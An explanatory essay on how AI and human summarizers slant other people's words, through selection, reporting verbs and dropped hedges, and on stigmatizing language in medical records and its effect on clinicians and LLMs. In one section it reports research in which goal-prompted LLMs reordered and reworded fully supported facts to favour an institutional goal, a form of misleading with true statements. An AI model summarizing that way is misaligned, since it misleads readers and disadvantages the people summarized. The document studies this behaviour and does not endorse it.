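# Whose perspective an AI summarizer encodes when it rewrites someone's own words

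## What does a summarizer decide when it rewrites someone's words?

A summary is a shorter text that stands in for a longer one, often for a reader who will never see the original. Clerks, doctors and journalists have long summarized other people's words. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now do some of that work. A summarizer is any system that produces a shorter or restructured version of a text or conversation. The speaker is the person whose spoken or written words it shortens or restructures.

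An extractive summary copies passages from the source, while an abstractive summary, the kind LLMs normally write, states the content in new words. In the comparison that *GenerationPrograms* (2025) reports, extractive summaries scored highest on faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports everything in the summary. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) judged a summary unfaithful if it contained any span of words that the source did not support, and they called such spans hallucinations.

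LLMs write fluent summaries, but good human summaries still have better content. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human-written ones. Annotators ranked the human version higher between 66 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the model. They rated the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent, but the human ones more informative and faithful.

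Medicine has adopted a kind of summarizer called an AI scribe, which records a consultation or meeting, transcribes it and drafts the official note. In *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, Ursin and Salloch (2026) stress that such a tool selects and rearranges information, so the draft already reflects judgments about what is relevant before the clinician opens it.

### Whose outlook a summary can carry

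A summary may reflect other people's outlooks besides the speaker's. Often the summarizer works from an intermediate record, such as an official's notes or an earlier summary, instead of the speaker's own words. A model that receives only the official's notes passes on the official's emphases as though they were the speaker's.

The institution has usually decided in advance which sections the form contains. Medical notes commonly follow a template called SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), and according to Ursin and Salloch, vendors often advertise that their AI scribes keep only the "useful" information under those headings. They also point out that clinical notes were selective long before AI.

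A summarizer also decides what reader to write for. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, gave two models 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court and asked for summaries suited to a judge, a prosecutor, an attorney for one side, or no particular reader. Three annotators with Swiss legal training read the summaries of ten rulings. In the criminal cases, they judged every summary that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the defense attorney to be favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than a fifth of those it wrote for the prosecutor. The prompts explain part of this difference, since the defense prompt told the model to begin with arguments supporting the client. Even so, one ruling produced several usable summaries, and Cho and colleagues observe that most evaluation methods assume each text has a single best one.

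A model's training text also gives it an outlook. *Clinician as editor*, a *Lancet* essay by Altschuler, Huntington and colleagues (2024), lists what shapes an AI scribe's draft besides the recording: past medical notes, the preferences of human annotators, and large amounts of internet text. The phrase a model is most likely to produce is therefore one that other people have used about other people. Switching vendors may not help much, because Liu and colleagues found a similar style across model families, with a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than human summarizers use.

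### The decisions

A summarizer decides what to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) studies this choice by tightening the length limit step by step, assuming that the least important material is dropped first. What counts as important depends on the genre. For their benchmark in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed different key facts for different genres, such as main arguments and supporting examples for an interview, and price and schedule for a booking call. The most faithful of the eight models they tested in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 89 percent on faithfulness and 53 percent on completeness. That model dates from 2024, but any model can score high on faithfulness and low on completeness, because leaving a fact out doesn't make the remaining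 sentences false.

The summarizer either attributes or asserts each statement it keeps. "The boiler broke in January" states the claim as fact, while "the tenant says the boiler broke in January" attributes it to her. Chuey, Luo and Markman (2023), in *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity*, tested a similar contrast with invented headlines. Some readers saw that tortoise breeders "believe" tortoises are becoming more popular pets, some that breeders "know" it, and some only the unattributed claim. Readers rated the unattributed claim as most clearly a matter of fact and the "believe" version as closest to opinion. The wording had a weaker effect on whether they thought the claim was true, and that effect disappeared when separate groups gave the two ratings. Attribution may therefore make a speaker's report look like one view among several more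 than it makes readers disbelieve her.

To attribute a statement, a summarizer has to choose a reporting verb. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky studied Wikipedia edits made to remove bias. They found that "say" and "state" are usually neutral, whereas "claim" casts doubt and "reveal" presupposes that the content is true. The word lists in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) put "admit" among the affirming verbs and "claim" among the doubting ones. When the subject is a person in a dispute, "admit" also implies that the fact counts against her. A summary that uses "admit" for statements that hurt her case and "claim" for those that help it presents only the damaging ones as true, without openly criticizing her.

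A summarizer can easily cut causes and circumstances, because the event still makes sense without them. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) describes an interview in which a man recounted early academic success and then a slide into addiction connected to family factors. A model's summary presented his entire life as revolving around addiction.

A summarizer can introduce evaluative words at any point. Recasens and colleagues give pairs such as "homes" and "McMansions", or "captured" and "liberated", which can describe the same thing but take different sides. In research on medical records, "stigmatizing language" means wording that doubts, blames or degrades a patient. Summarizers can also change the overall tone. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, compared media interviews and product reviews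 with their summaries and found that the framing changed in roughly 15 percent of cases for most models and 34.5 percent for one. Those models were small or are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of current rates.

A summarizer decides whether to keep a speaker's hesitation and emotion. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and most were 1.5 to 2 times more likely to raise the expressed certainty than to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had offered a lung disease as a possible explanation, and the reworded version stated it as the explanation. The human raters in their validation study agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain, and none of the material was personal testimony, so the rates may not apply to people telling their own stories. Research cited in *Modeling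 Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) found that hedges make witness reports less credible, though they make scientists and journalists more trusted. Removing a witness's hedges may therefore make her more believable, but for something she did not quite say. The psychologists who read Subbiah and colleagues' summaries for emotion repeatedly noted that the models had omitted or glossed over weighty events.

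A summarizer also usually changes first person to third, which introduces a narrator other than the speaker. Subbiah and colleagues print two summaries of one woman's life story. The human summarizer wrote that she "feels she had" a very happy childhood, and quoted her words for it. The model wrote that she "had a happy and relatively simple childhood", which presents her view of her past as the narrator's.

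### One statement, three true summaries

The following example is invented. A tenant makes this statement to a housing officer:

> I didn't pay the whole rent in March, I know that. They'd cut my hours at the bakery, and the boiler had been broken since January, so I was spending money on electric heaters. I rang the landlord about it, three times I think, maybe four. Nobody came. I told him I'd pay the rest when he fixed it. I was frightened, honestly, because my little boy has asthma. I've paid half of what I owe since then. I don't want to lose the flat.

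Suppose that all of it is true. The first summary favors the tenant:

> The boiler in her flat had been broken since January, and nobody came despite repeated calls to the landlord. With her hours cut and electric heaters to pay for, and worried about her asthmatic son, she fell short on the March rent. She has already repaid half.

The second favors the landlord:

> The tenant admits that she underpaid the March rent and has yet to clear the debt. She told the landlord that the balance would have to wait for a boiler repair. She claims to have telephoned him about the boiler but is unsure how often.

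The third suits the case file:

> Arrears: March rent, part-paid; half of shortfall since cleared. Factors: reduced income, heating costs. Disrepair: boiler, from January, reported by phone. Household: vulnerable child (asthma). Tenant wishes to keep tenancy.

| Decision | Tenant's version | Landlord's version | Case file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to keep | Leads with the boiler; omits the condition she set | Leads with the debt; omits the half she repaid | Keeps what fits a heading; omits that nobody came |
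| Attribute or assert | Asserts her account as fact | Attributes it to her | Asserts it, with no source named |
| Reporting verb | None | "Admits" for the debt, "claims" for the calls | "Reported", with nobody reporting |
| Causes and circumstances | Boiler, heaters and lost hours lead to the shortfall | Lost hours and heaters gone | Listed, but not joined to one another |
| Evaluative words | "Fell short", "already" | "Underpaid", "has yet to clear" | "Arrears", "vulnerable" |
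| Hesitation and emotion | Fear kept, uncertainty dropped | Uncertainty kept, fear dropped | Both dropped |
| First to third person | A narrator close to her | A narrator at a distance from her | Almost no person at all |

A line-by-line check against the statement would find no errors in any of these summaries, but a manager deciding whether to start eviction proceedings could reasonably act differently depending on which one they read. The case file is also less neutral than it looks. It includes the broken boiler and the phone report but omits that the landlord sent no one, perhaps because the form has a heading for disrepair but none for how the landlord responded.

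### False summaries and slanted ones

A summary is false if it contains something its source does not support. A summary that is fully supported can still be slanted, if its selection, order or wording pushes the reader toward one party's conclusion more than another equally supported summary would. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements "paltering". An LLM can produce the same effect whether or not it intends to.

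Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured slant in summaries with the facts held fixed. Each of their 160 scenarios contains six facts stipulated as true, three in favor of a decision and three against. Twelve models summarized each set twice, once under a neutral instruction and once in an institutional role with a goal, such as getting more people to take up a financial product. The models included over 98 percent of both the favorable and the adverse facts either way, but the goal changed the order and wording. With a goal, the favorable fact in a pair of one favorable and one adverse fact came first about 11 percentage points more often on average. Wording, scored from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (for it), moved toward the goal in all twelve models, by 0.2 on average. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

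The experiment used artificial scenarios and explicit goals, and another model scored the wording. The facts concerned products and policies, whereas a speaker's account of her own life gives a summarizer far more to cut than six sentences do. Still, the experiment separates the two failures cleanly, and checking only factual support would have missed most of what changed.

A reader can show that a summary is false by pointing to the offending sentence and the source, but showing slant requires comparing the summary with another that the writer could have produced. This is why Giannouris and colleagues needed two outputs for every scenario. Even within a single sentence, the biased word can be hard to find. When Recasens and colleagues trained a program to identify the word that made a Wikipedia sentence biased, it succeeded 34 percent of the time, and people did only slightly better.

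### Why no summary is free of perspective

A summarizer that copies the speaker's own words doesn't have to choose reporting verbs or new adjectives, but it still has to choose which passages to include. For example, it could extract this passage from the tenant's statement: "I didn't pay the whole rent in March, I know that. I told him I'd pay the rest when he fixed it." Every word is hers, but this selection would help the landlord's case.

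Leaving the reader unspecified does not make a summary neutral either. In Cho and colleagues' data, evaluators scored summaries from one party's side, and the summaries written for no specified reader often leaned toward that party, sometimes more than those written for the party's own attorney. The differences were small relative to the spread of the scores, so this is suggestive at most. Balancing the parties evenly is also a perspective, because it treats the tenant's statement as one side of a rent dispute when she may have thought she was reporting a broken boiler.

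Shortening a text means deciding what to leave out, which requires a standard of what matters, and that standard comes from somebody's purpose. Subbiah and colleagues make the same point about both human and machine interpreters. Social scientists deal with this difficulty by stating their positionality, meaning how their background and standpoint shape what they find in other people's words.

Some summaries are still better than others. One that left out the boiler would serve the tenant worse than one that mentioned it last, and anyone with her statement could see that, but a manager who has only the case file could not.

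## How do medical records discredit patients, and does the wording change their care?

A doctor meeting a new patient is often in the same position as that manager. Before she hears the patient, she may read the electronic health record (EHR), the patient's digital file of notes, results and treatments. Other clinicians wrote those notes, largely by condensing what the patient told them. Researchers who study the notes are therefore studying how human summarizers describe the people whose words they shorten. Their findings also matter for AI summaries of medical histories, because an LLM works from the same notes.

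### Doubt, blame and maligning

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides stigmatizing language into three types. It draws on earlier classifications, including *How words discredit* (McArthur and colleagues, 2026), a taxonomy of such language in health records.

Doubt is language that questions whether the patient's account of symptoms or history is true. Blame attributes a missed treatment or bad outcome to the patient's failings and leaves out the obstacles the patient faced. Maligning covers insults, stereotypes and unflattering details about a patient's behavior, mood or background. The examples below come from the case notes that Huang and colleagues wrote for their experiment. "ED" means emergency department, and "PCP" means primary care provider.

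| Type | Stigmatizing wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'" | "still has 10/10 pain" |
| Doubt | "Poor effort with range of motion testing" | "Range of motion testing is limited by discomfort" |
| Blame | "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" | "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" |
| Blame | "no-showed for his last PCP appointment" | "had difficulty getting to a recent PCP appointment" |
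| Maligning | "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" | "has about 8–10 pain crises per year" |
| Maligning | "Based on a Google search, he has decided he has fibromyalgia" | "he believes he may have fibromyalgia", from "his own research" |

The two versions sometimes give different information. Both versions of the note about the missed appointment mention that the patient has moved and now has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop in a manual wheelchair. Only the neutral version gives this as the reason he struggled to reach the appointment and could not refill a prescription. The stigmatizing version reports the move and the missed appointment without connecting them, and describes the patient as "poorly compliant" with the drug. The case file in the tenant's example separated her debt from its causes in the same way.

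Other researchers define stigmatizing language differently. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou, 2022) includes language that suggests danger, such as "belligerent" or "combative". *Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* (Park and colleagues, 2021) found five categories in 600 clinic notes. According to Hopkins CIM's *Words Do No Harm*, an article about that research, one category is wording that presents the doctor as giving orders, as in "She was told to discontinue". *Understanding Stigmatizing Language Lexicons* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four published lexicons, or fixed word lists, and found no agreed standard.

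*Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) separates doubts about a patient's sincerity from doubts about her competence. A doctor who writes that a patient "claims" to take her pills suggests that she may be lying. A doctor who calls her a "poor historian", a medical term, suggests that she can't give a reliable account of her own illness even if she is honest.

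### Quotation marks and reporting verbs

Quoting a patient in medical notes can undermine her perspective. *Testimonial Injustice* (2021), an earlier study by Beach and others, examined 600 clinic notes and identified three signs of disbelief. The first is quotation marks, as in a patient who had a "reaction" to a medication. The second is judgment words such as "claims" and "insists". The third is the evidential, a sentence that presents the patient's experience as hearsay, such as "she says she has a headache" instead of "she has a headache".

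"Reaction" is an ordinary medical word, and a doctor who believed the patient could have used it without quotation marks. By adding them, she attributes the word to the patient and avoids endorsing it. Huang and colleagues do the same in one of their stigmatizing notes, where a man with liver disease misses doses because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and the quotation marks make his explanation sound like an excuse.

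Quotations can also make a patient look ridiculous. Hopkins CIM lists a note that a bandage got "a li'l wet" as an example of racial or class stereotyping. Another doctor recorded that a patient was sure he did not have prostate cancer because "his bowels are working just fine", which highlights the patient's poor reasoning.

Readers disagree about what quotations convey, however. *Beyond Words*, a paper on teaching medical students to write notes, recommends a pair of sample notes that Anna Goddu and colleagues wrote for an experiment in 2018. When the researchers asked participants what had conveyed the writer's attitude, some thought quoting the patient showed empathy. Others thought the quotations signaled low social status or hinted that he was making things up. Quoting a full sentence because the patient put it well probably reads differently from quoting a single word that the doctor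 could have replaced with an ordinary equivalent. Beach and colleagues left quotation marks out of their 2025 count because clinicians often use them without expressing doubt.

Reporting verbs vary in strength. Recasens and colleagues found on Wikipedia that "claim" casts doubt on what follows. "Insist" suggests that somebody has already disagreed, so a reader may infer that the doctor had reason to disagree. What the patient insists on also matters. Beach and colleagues treated "he insists he has stopped drinking" as a question of credibility, but excluded "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which makes the man sound demanding rather than dishonest.

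Milder verbs are harder to judge. The notes by Goddu and colleagues contrast a patient who arrives "with 10/10 pain" and one "stating he has 10/10 pain". According to *Beyond Words*, the first wording presents the pain as fact and the second presents it as subjective, even suspicious. Yet Lee, Aysola and colleagues (2024) point out in *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* that doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years, and many may use such verbs to sound impartial.

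Lee and colleagues suggest more neutral wording, but their examples show why deleting verbs such as "reports" is not a complete solution. They would replace "She reports taking all her medications" with "She took all her medications", although the doctor did not see her take them. They would also replace a patient's belief that his hepatitis C is inactive with a statement that he does not have active hepatitis, which turns his opinion into a medical finding. Attribution lets the next doctor know where information came from. It becomes unfair when clinicians attribute some patients' statements but record other patients' statements as fact, which comparisons between groups can detect.

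### How often clinicians write this way, and about whom

Most of these comparisons report odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1.29 means the odds are 29 percent higher in one group than in another. The table shows four large American studies, including *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025), which examined maternity records. The last column compares Black with White patients after adjustment for other differences between them.

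| Study | Records | What the researchers counted | How common | Black compared with White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelstein and colleagues | 48,651 hospital admission notes | Words from lists for diabetes, substance use and pain | 2.5% of notes | 0.67 percentage points more |
| Lee and colleagues | 54,936 hospital admission notes | 13 terms, including "claims", "reports" and "denies" | 71.0% of notes | Odds ratio 1.21 |
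| Beach and colleagues | 13,065,081 notes from four medical fields | Explicit attacks on the patient's credibility | 0.82% of notes | Odds ratio 1.29 |
| Hulchafo and colleagues | 206,248 notes on 18,646 patients admitted to give birth | Four broad categories of stigmatizing language | 49.3% of patients | Odds ratio 1.16 |

The figures range from under 1 percent to 71 percent mainly because the researchers counted different things. In the notes that Lee and colleagues studied, "denies" and "reports" each appeared in about 42 percent, while "claims" appeared in 0.27 percent. Readers who regard "reports" as neutral have good reason to disregard the 71 percent figure.

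The maternity figure is high partly because it counts every patient with at least one flagged sentence in any of her notes, and patients had 11 notes each on average. The categories were also broad. "Complained of itching on palms/soles" counted as describing a difficult patient, and a nurse writing that they "received" a patient in a room counted as using authoritarian language. The researchers' software found language that questioned the patient's credibility in the notes of only 16 of the 18,646 women, though it was least accurate at detecting that category.

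The 2.5 percent that Himmelstein and colleagues report may be too low. Their published list includes "abuse", which appeared 3,478 times in notes about patients with substance use disorders, but they counted only 209 of those notes as containing any stigmatizing term. If "abuse" had counted, those 209 notes would have to average about 17 uses each, so the 2.5 percent probably rests on a narrower set of words than the published list. Counting every word on the list would have made the figure too high, because the list also includes "failure", which appeared 25,899 times, presumably most often in phrases such as "heart failure". ACSH's opinion piece on the study, *Do Physicians Really Use Stigmatizing Words in Medical Records?*, objects more generally that counting words without their context does not show stigma.

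Researchers have trained models to take a word's context into account. Beach and colleagues trained a language model on excerpts that people had labeled, and it classified 92 percent of test excerpts correctly. Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* that Sun and colleagues (2022) studied 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at an academic medical center in Illinois. Sun and colleagues chose 15 descriptors, such as "refused", "agitated" and "compliant", and trained a model to separate negative uses from positive and irrelevant ones. Black patients had 2.54 times the adjusted odds of having at least one negative descriptor in their records, a difference of 5.6 more negative notes per 100 patients.

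Studies that define discrediting language very differently have found more of it in notes about Black patients. *Testimonial Injustice* found the same pattern in 9,251 notes that 165 physicians wrote in one internal medicine practice in 2017. Notes about Black patients had 48 percent higher odds of containing a quotation and 25 percent higher odds of containing a judgment word than notes about White patients, and they used more evidentials. Notes about women had 22 percent higher odds of containing a quotation than notes about men, but did not differ in judgment words or evidentials.

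Most of the differences are modest. If 0.7 percent of notes about White patients undermine their credibility, an odds ratio of 1.29 implies about 0.9 percent for comparable Black patients, or two more notes in every thousand. Beach and colleagues call the explicit terms "the tip of an iceberg", since doctors can also convey doubt through quotation marks and hearsay constructions. That is plausible, but clinicians are also more likely to use these less explicit signs without meaning to express doubt.

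The pattern does not hold for every minority group or every term. In the 13 million notes, Hispanic patients had about the same odds as White patients of having their credibility questioned, and Asian patients had lower odds. Doctors were also more likely to call Asian patients "good historians", which Beach and colleagues suspect reflects low expectations of people whom doctors perceive as foreign. Black patients' notes contained more of every discrediting term except those about drug seeking, perhaps because clinicians recognize that stereotype and avoid it. In the maternity records, clinicians used both more stigmatizing and more positive language about Black patients.

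Some researchers found no racial gap, or a gap in the opposite direction. The conference abstract *Words Matter* reports no significant difference by race in the terms it covers. David Markowitz, a psychologist of language, analyzed 1.8 million medical records and found that physicians used fewer negative emotion words about Black patients than about White ones, according to the University of Oregon's *Study finds bias in how doctors talk to Black, female patients*. His result doesn't directly contradict the other findings, because emotion words are a different measure from doubt, but it shows that the gap researchers find depends on which words they count.

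How often stigmatizing language appears also varies with the patient's condition and the setting. Himmelstein and colleagues found stigmatizing terms about the patient's condition in 6.9 percent of notes on patients with diabetes, 3.4 percent for substance use disorders and 0.7 percent for chronic pain. In all three groups, the terms were more common in notes about Black patients. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* examined 93,107 notes from the largest municipal health system for low-income patients in the United States. Rates were highest among patients who had several illnesses, were homeless, or had drug or alcohol disorders. Much of the language came from social workers, counselors and psychologists, who mostly saw patients with behavioral health needs.

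### What the associations cannot show

A difference between groups does not show why clinicians wrote what they did. Black and White patients in these records also differed in age, insurance, diagnoses and the departments that treated them. When Beach and colleagues adjusted for such factors in the 13 million notes, the odds ratio for discrediting language fell from 1.55 to 1.29. In the maternity records, adjustment lowered it from 1.39 to 1.16. Patients may still differ in ways that databases don't capture, such as how often they actually missed doses or gave inconsistent accounts. Adjustment can also hide bias. If clinicians diagnose substance use disorders more readily in Black patients, then comparing only patients with the same diagnosis removes some of the bias the researchers want to measure.

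The maternity records also lacked race data for 45 percent of patients, so Hulchafo and colleagues estimated race from names and neighborhoods.

Lee and colleagues checked whether clinicians write differently about the two groups in general by repeating their analysis with neutral words such as "a" and "the". They found no difference by race. They still caution that doubt words may not reflect what a clinician thinks of a patient, and that nobody has established whether routine doubt words convey doubt to the next reader.

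It is also hard to tell whether the wording affects care or only accompanies an attitude that does. CAPC's *Words Have Power*, a guide for palliative care clinicians, describes a woman in her 40s with abdominal pain who had undergone surgery for endometrial cancer. She said someone had stolen her oxycodone. Her physician wrote that the pills were "apparently stolen" and quoted her as saying that she was "not a dopehead". Nobody prescribed opioids for her again, and later scans showed that some of the cancer remained. The wording may have influenced the decision to stop prescribing, or a physician who already distrusted her may have both chosen those words and withheld the drug.

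*Physician Use of Stigmatizing Language in Patient Medical Records* cites survey evidence that physicians' attitudes may affect both their wording and the care they give. Emergency physicians who used the word "sickler" for people with sickle cell disease were more likely to have negative attitudes toward them, and physicians with those attitudes followed national guidelines on pain treatment less closely. *Using natural language processing to detect stigmatizing provider language* (Walker, 2024) found no link between stigmatizing language in intensive care records and opioid prescribing, but found that patients whose records contained such language discharged themselves more often.

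### Some flagged terms are useful

Clinicians can reply that much of this language gives the next doctor information they need. A patient who has stopped taking insulin, or who used cocaine while pregnant, needs different care. Yet the maternity study counted notes about cocaine use as stigmatizing. In one of its examples of questioning a patient's credibility, a woman said she had tested negative for tuberculosis, and the clinician added that this information "did not come from her faxed records", which lets a colleague know that the result is still unconfirmed.

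Beach and colleagues accept part of this reply. They do not want to stop clinicians from recording doubt when a patient is lying or misremembering, and they do not infer from any one word that a particular clinician is biased. They are concerned that clinicians express doubt more often about one group. They recommend describing the specific problem, for example by writing "patient is uncertain of some details" instead of "poor historian". They also suggest designing AI note-writing tools so that they avoid the discrediting terms.

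Neutral wording is often more useful to a doctor as well as kinder. Hopkins CIM quotes a note about a woman who "has not been taking iron because it makes her constipated". A doctor who reads this can prescribe a different form of iron, but one who reads only that she is "noncompliant" first has to find out why. Similarly, writing that a patient "claims" something adds only suspicion if the doctor has no reason for doubt. If there is a reason, such as a blood test that contradicts the patient, the doctor can record the result instead.

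### Experiments with human readers

Researchers can separate the effect of a note's wording from the writer's attitude by writing the notes themselves and assigning them to readers at random. Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and residents at one academic medical center a note about a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease who had come to the emergency department in severe pain. Half received a version with stigmatizing phrases adapted from real records, and half received a neutral version describing the same medical situation. The stigmatizing version mentioned, for instance, that he had been "hanging out with friends outside McDonald's".

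Readers of the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient. They averaged 20.3 on a scale from 7 (most negative) to 35 (most positive), compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his pain treatment from a list of options. Their choices averaged 4.7 after the stigmatizing note and 5.3 after the neutral one, on an intensity scale from 2 to 7. Residents had more negative attitudes than students whichever note they read.

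Forty-five percent of those who read the stigmatizing version of the note thought its author had a neutral or positive attitude toward the patient, compared with 88 percent of those who read the neutral version. When the researchers then asked which features conveyed an attitude, many participants could point to them. Such language may therefore influence readers who would recognize it if asked to look for it.

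The experiment shows that the differences in wording, taken together, affected decisions about an imaginary patient. Because the notes differed in about 20 places, it can't show which phrases mattered, and real notes rarely contain so many such phrases. The participants were trainees at one hospital, and only 54 percent of those invited took part.

Other experiments changed less of the text. Himmelstein and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians were less likely to recommend treatment for a "substance abuser" than for someone with a "substance use disorder". Sheth and colleagues (2025) tested stigmatizing language in a randomized trial with trainees who made decisions about patients with substance use disorders. Huang and colleagues cite that trial and the experiment by Goddu and colleagues as evidence that stigmatizing notes lead physicians to disregard objective facts and treat patients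 less aggressively.

### Experiments with LLM readers

Huang and colleagues tested the same question on LLMs in May 2026. Some of the team, including Beach, had worked on the experiment by Goddu and colleagues, and the team adapted its sickle cell note. They added notes about obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain that no laboratory test can confirm. Clinical experts wrote a neutral version of each note and up to 21 stigmatizing replacements for it, seven each for doubt, blame and maligning. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

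The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each model read the neutral note and 14 versions with different types and amounts of stigmatizing language. Each of these 15 notes came in 128 variants that changed details such as the patient's name, age, gender and race, which made 1,920 questions per model for each condition. The models had little or no opportunity to reason before answering, except in a separate test.

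Each question asked the model to act as a clinician and choose one of four treatments. The least responsive option scored 0, two intermediate options scored 50, and the most comprehensive scored 100. For the patient with cirrhosis, the lowest-scoring option was to stress the importance of following treatment, and the highest-scoring option added hospital admission to drain fluid and a referral for a liver transplant evaluation. The models also answered ten questions about their attitude toward the patient, such as how much they respected him and how likely he was to exaggerate his discomfort.

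All nine models chose less intensive treatment overall after reading stigmatizing notes, although some barely changed their decisions for certain conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted both treatment and attitude scores by a statistically significant amount. The shifts grew steadily as more stigmatizing sentences were added, which is more convincing than the statistical significance, because the test treats the 128 nearly identical variants of each note as separate cases.

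Doubt reduced treatment scores the most and attitude scores the least, while blame reduced attitude scores the most. This makes sense given the questions. Whether to treat pain depends on whether the patient is really in pain, so language that casts doubt on his report undermines the main reason for treatment. Treatment scores fell the most for fibromyalgia, and Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the models had fewer objective findings to rely on. The attitude questions, by contrast, included how likely the patient was to ignore medical advice or abuse drugs. A model that reads that he "refused" several treatments may rate him lower simply because it accepts the note as accurate.

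For the same reason, the attitude scores don't justify one of the conclusions Huang and colleagues draw from them, that stigmatizing language damages a model's "underlying computational representation of the patient" even when its treatment decision stays fair. They examined only the models' answers to a questionnaire designed for people, not the models' internal workings.

The wording affected the answers far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. A test that changed only those details would have suggested that the models were fair. But if clinicians express more doubt in their notes about Black patients, as most of the large record studies indicate, a model that ignores race could still recommend less care for them because of that wording. No one has yet measured both the difference in wording and its effect on a model's recommendations together on real records.

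### Why extra reasoning and neutralizing helped so little

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that had shown the most bias for each condition. The first, letting the model reason at length before it answered, reduced the effect of stigmatizing language on treatment decisions, but scores still fell as the amount of that language rose. It barely helped Gemini on the cirrhosis notes with the most stigmatizing language.

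The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then base its decision on the rewrite. The instructions defined doubt, blame and maligning, and required the model to keep every clinically relevant fact and add nothing. This worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty identifying stigmatizing language but still respond to it.

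Some of the remaining gap may also come from information missing from the stigmatizing notes. In the stigmatizing sickle cell note, nothing connects the patient's move to the appointment he missed. A model told to add no interpretations can change "no-showed" to "missed", but it can't restore the reason. "Poor effort" in a knee examination likewise omits that discomfort limited the movement. Even perfectly polite rewrites would therefore have contained less in the patient's favor than the experts' neutral notes did. The researchers could test this explanation by asking people to rewrite the stigmatizing notes under the same rules and giving those versions to the models.

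This also complicates the main result, because some of the replacements changed what a reader could reasonably conclude as well as the tone. The neutral cirrhosis note states as fact that the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while in the stigmatizing version he "claims" it. The stigmatizing version gives a doctor considering a transplant referral weaker evidence that he has stopped drinking, even if the verb is unfair.

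The experiment has other limits. The researchers wrote all the notes and used only one underlying case for each condition. Twenty-one stigmatizing phrases in one short note is extreme, though the single-sentence test is closer to ordinary records. The models had to pick from four options, whereas a doctor could ask another question or call the pharmacy. More treatment is also not always better. In the knee pain case, the top-scoring option was to order a scan and refer the patient to a surgeon, as he had asked.

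None of the models wrote a summary, so the experiment shows how they respond to a doctor's wording but not how they would summarize it. A summarizer that reads "claims to have remained abstinent" might copy the verb, replace it with "reports" or drop the attribution altogether. The neutralizing step comes closest to summarizing, but in that step the models were explicitly told to look for problematic wording.

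## When does a summary wrong someone as a source of knowledge?

A patient whose notes say that she "claims" to be in pain may get weaker treatment as a result. Philosophers argue that the writer can wrong her even if her treatment stays the same, by giving her word less weight than it deserves. Miranda Fricker gave this kind of wrong its usual name in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) and defined it as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a ...". Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed note in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) that Black feminist scholars had already explored similar ideas, and that critics fault Fricker for not fully acknowledging them.

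### Disbelief and missing concepts

Fricker begins the book's first chapter, *Testimonial Injustice* (also the title of the study of clinic notes by Beach and others), with a duty she considers obvious: a hearer should give a speaker as much credibility as the evidence supports. A speaker who gets less has a credibility deficit. If the deficit comes from the hearer's prejudice, it is a testimonial injustice. The cases that concern Fricker most involve identity prejudice, which is prejudice against people because of their social group.

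One of Fricker's examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie. She has good reason to, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains, because Ripley has rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. Dickie's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts," treating her evidence as a feeling. He may mean it kindly, and may not notice that he is using her sex against her. Fricker thinks prejudice often works this way, through stereotypes that people absorb without believing them, so it can affect hearers who would sincerely reject it.

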